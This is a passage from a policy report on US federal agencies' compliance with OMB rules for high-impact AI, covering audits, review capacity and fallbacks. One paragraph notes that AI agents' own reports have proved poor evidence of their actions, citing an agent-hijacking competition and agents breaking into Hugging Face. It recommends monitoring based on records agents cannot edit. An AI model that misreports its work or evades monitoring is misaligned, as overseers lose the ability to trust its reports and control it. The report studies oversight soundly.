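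That should help with chatbots, because thousands of harmless prompts can together reveal what an agency is working on. Critics still worry about another provision, which reserves the government's right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it is unclear what the phrase means.

### How many systems comply

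There appears to be no public total of compliant systems. The 445 high-impact uses make up 12% of the 2025 inventory, while the two categories they replaced made up roughly 16% of the smaller 2024 inventory, or about 340 uses, according to FedScoop. The number of uses therefore rose even though their share fell. Roughly 40% of the fall in share comes from NASA's 407 additional entries, almost none of which are high-impact.

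FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best survey of what happened in April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their updated inventories.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported all the required information for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Said its one high-impact use complied |
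| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and had no independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet comply |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Copilot |
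| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no update and did not respond |

The agencies supplied this information themselves, and a completed field doesn't prove that anyone did the test well. The VA's 90 uses also exclude the chatbots that clinicians use for patient notes, because the VA had not classed them as high-impact. An agency can be right to relabel a system as no longer high-impact, since a Copilot that only drafts emails shouldn't need an appeals process. But when an agency does this just before the deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the rules.

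DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for several weeks when the deadline passed. It completed most of the missing sections months late and moved some systems back from deployment, according to FedScoop's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. FedScoop also reported that Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers without justifying the change, which appears to conflict with OMB's rule that agencies publish a summary of the reasons.

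The lateness is hard to excuse, because the Biden administration introduced similar practices in March 2024, which gave agencies about two years to prepare.

Waivers are very rare. FedScoop identified one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived the independent review even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Agencies have little reason to seek waivers when they can reclassify a system or call it a pilot, so the number of waivers is a poor measure of how many systems operate without the safeguards.

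An agency that reports no high-impact uses may also have misclassified its AI uses. The Small Business Administration listed none in April. In September, its inspector general found that it needed better classifications and an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

### Tax models without test records

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration interviewed programme managers and data scientists at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and examined how the agency had documented data checks for high-impact models in its inventory. One of the five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

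IRS staff said they had done the checks, and the auditors did not find that the models gave wrong results. But without records, nobody can confirm or repeat those checks. If a model began flagging the wrong tax returns, a new data scientist could not tell whether the data had changed or had been unsuitable from the start. Managers admitted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across government.

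The IRS agreed to standardise its data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's April deadline. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any system that lacked an assessment by that deadline.

### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases: four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at the VA and two at GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety, so the findings don't show how common any problem is across government.

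None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. OMB had told GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share contract terms, test methods and prices. Officials at all four agencies, including GSA, told GAO that they weren't prepared to contribute because their policies didn't require them to collect lessons. One agency may therefore accept a contract without testing rights after another has learned to avoid such contracts. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

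The 44 contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22. The study is therefore good evidence of the problems the memo was meant to solve, but it can't show whether the new contract terms work.

### How much a reviewer can check

The VA's inspectors, the tax auditors and GAO did not measure how many AI errors human reviewers catch, and no federal figure appears to be public. The indirect evidence is mixed. FDA staff caught some of the guidance documents Elsa invented, but the VA's safety reports include no case of a clinician catching a chatbot error. The doctors in the study of AI-written notes checked them more carefully than most clinicians could before signing a note.

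The time available for such checks is easy to calculate. Suppose, in another invented example, that the benefits assistant drafts 1,000 letters a day and that a full check takes six minutes. Checking every letter takes

1,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 100 hours a day

If each examiner can spend five hours a day on reviews, the office needs 20 examiners. It has eight, who can either fully check 400 of the 1,000 letters or spend 2.4 minutes on each. After staff cuts it has five, who can either fully check 250 or spend 1.5 minutes on each.

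In this hypothetical case, 183 of the 1,000 letters contain an error, as in the earlier ten-step example. A full check catches 80% of the errors, a 2.4-minute skim catches 40%, and a 1.5-minute skim catches 25%. The examiners could also concentrate on risky letters, such as those that cut a payment. The riskiest 400 letters are assumed to contain 70% of the errors, and the riskiest 250 to contain half.

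| How examiners spend their time | Wrong letters mailed with eight examiners | Wrong letters mailed with five |
|---|---|---|
| Skim every letter | 110 | 137 |
| Fully check a random selection | 124 | 146 |
| Fully check the riskiest letters | 81 | 110 |

With these figures, five examiners who fully check the riskiest letters do as well as eight who skim everything. But this works only if the office knows which letters are risky. It should also check a few of the remaining letters at random, because otherwise it would never discover that it had sorted them badly. Checking twenty a day would take two hours.

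Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department was describing this shortage when he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He is probably right that people can't review every output. He would instead have AI tools do the work and "then report back to us", as Will quotes him. But an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, as the hijacking competition and the Hugging Face incident both showed. Rojas also wants continuous monitoring, which would help if it draws on records that the agent can't edit.

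OPM's hiring guidance has the same problem. The AI saves much less time if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning for every applicant, but if the official only skims them, the agency loses its best reason for exempting the tool from the safeguards.

### Fallbacks without generative AI

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) lists 16 policy options based on published research, interviews and a meeting of experts. GAO presents them as choices, not recommendations, and they concern cybersecurity tools, not benefits letters or hiring.

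One option is a "deterministic" fallback for critical cybersecurity functions, meaning software that follows strict rules and gives predictable results. GAO's definition of a fallback also includes manual procedures. An organisation would switch to the fallback when its AI fails, becomes unavailable or produces results that don't fit its purpose. A network defence tool, for example, could return to fixed rules that block known malicious addresses. These rules would miss new attacks that a language model might recognise, but they would keep working if the agency suddenly had to stop using the model.

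A benefits agency could apply the idea by keeping a standard letter that ordinary software fills in with the payment and the deadline. An examiner would have to add an explanation of any unusual reduction. The fallback is also useful only if staff still know how to work without the assistant. GAO lists maintaining the workforce's current cybersecurity skills as a separate option, and an agency could do this by running the fallback for one day every few months.

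Another option is to require a human to authorise consequential actions that an AI tool initiates. This could stop a tool from disconnecting a hospital's network over a false alarm, but it would slow the defence against attackers that move as fast as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A defender could let the software isolate a single computer immediately but require approval before it shuts down a whole network. OMB acknowledges in M-25-21 that human approval isn't practicable for a safety mechanism that must act immediately.

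### The case for lighter rules

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that agencies often get only outdated technology because buying it and clearing its security take too long, according to FedScoop. The VA's contract-cancelling program, for example, ran on an older model that the department already had under contract.

Some agencies have built systems they can't deploy because nobody has settled who must approve them, according to ATARC's *Adopting an AI Enhanced Risk Based Approach* (2026). ATARC, a nonprofit that brings officials and vendors together, attributes this to overlapping reviews and uncoordinated oversight, not to a lack of oversight. Its diagnosis is plausible, but the size of the problem is hard to judge without knowing how many systems are waiting and for how long.

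More guidance would not necessarily tell officials what to do. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model to classify 684 federal AI documents, including proposals that never took effect. Public administration received more attention than most sectors. But for nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described detailed measures.

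Delay also does harm when the existing process is worse than the AI. None of the audits measured errors in the manual work that AI would replace. The clinical notes study provides only limited evidence, since clinicians invented slightly more information than the model but omitted less. OMB requires impact assessments to compare AI with the existing process, so agencies should be able to produce better evidence.

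Suppose that examiners working alone make errors in 6% of 1,000 daily letters and the assistant makes them in 4%. Each working day of delay then causes 20 extra wrong letters, and a review lasting 125 working days causes 2,500. But suppose there is a chance *p* that the assistant has a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 12%, and that without a review the agency would take 250 working days to notice. The fault would cause 60 × 250 = 15,000 more wrong letters than the manual process. If the review is certain to find the fault, it prevents more errors than it causes when

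15,000 × p > 2,500 × (1 − p)

which means that *p* must be above about 14%. A review that took only 10 working days would cost 200 letters and would be worth doing if *p* were above about 1.3%. An agency that keeps test letters ready and knows who must approve the result could probably finish in that time, without dropping any of the seven practices.
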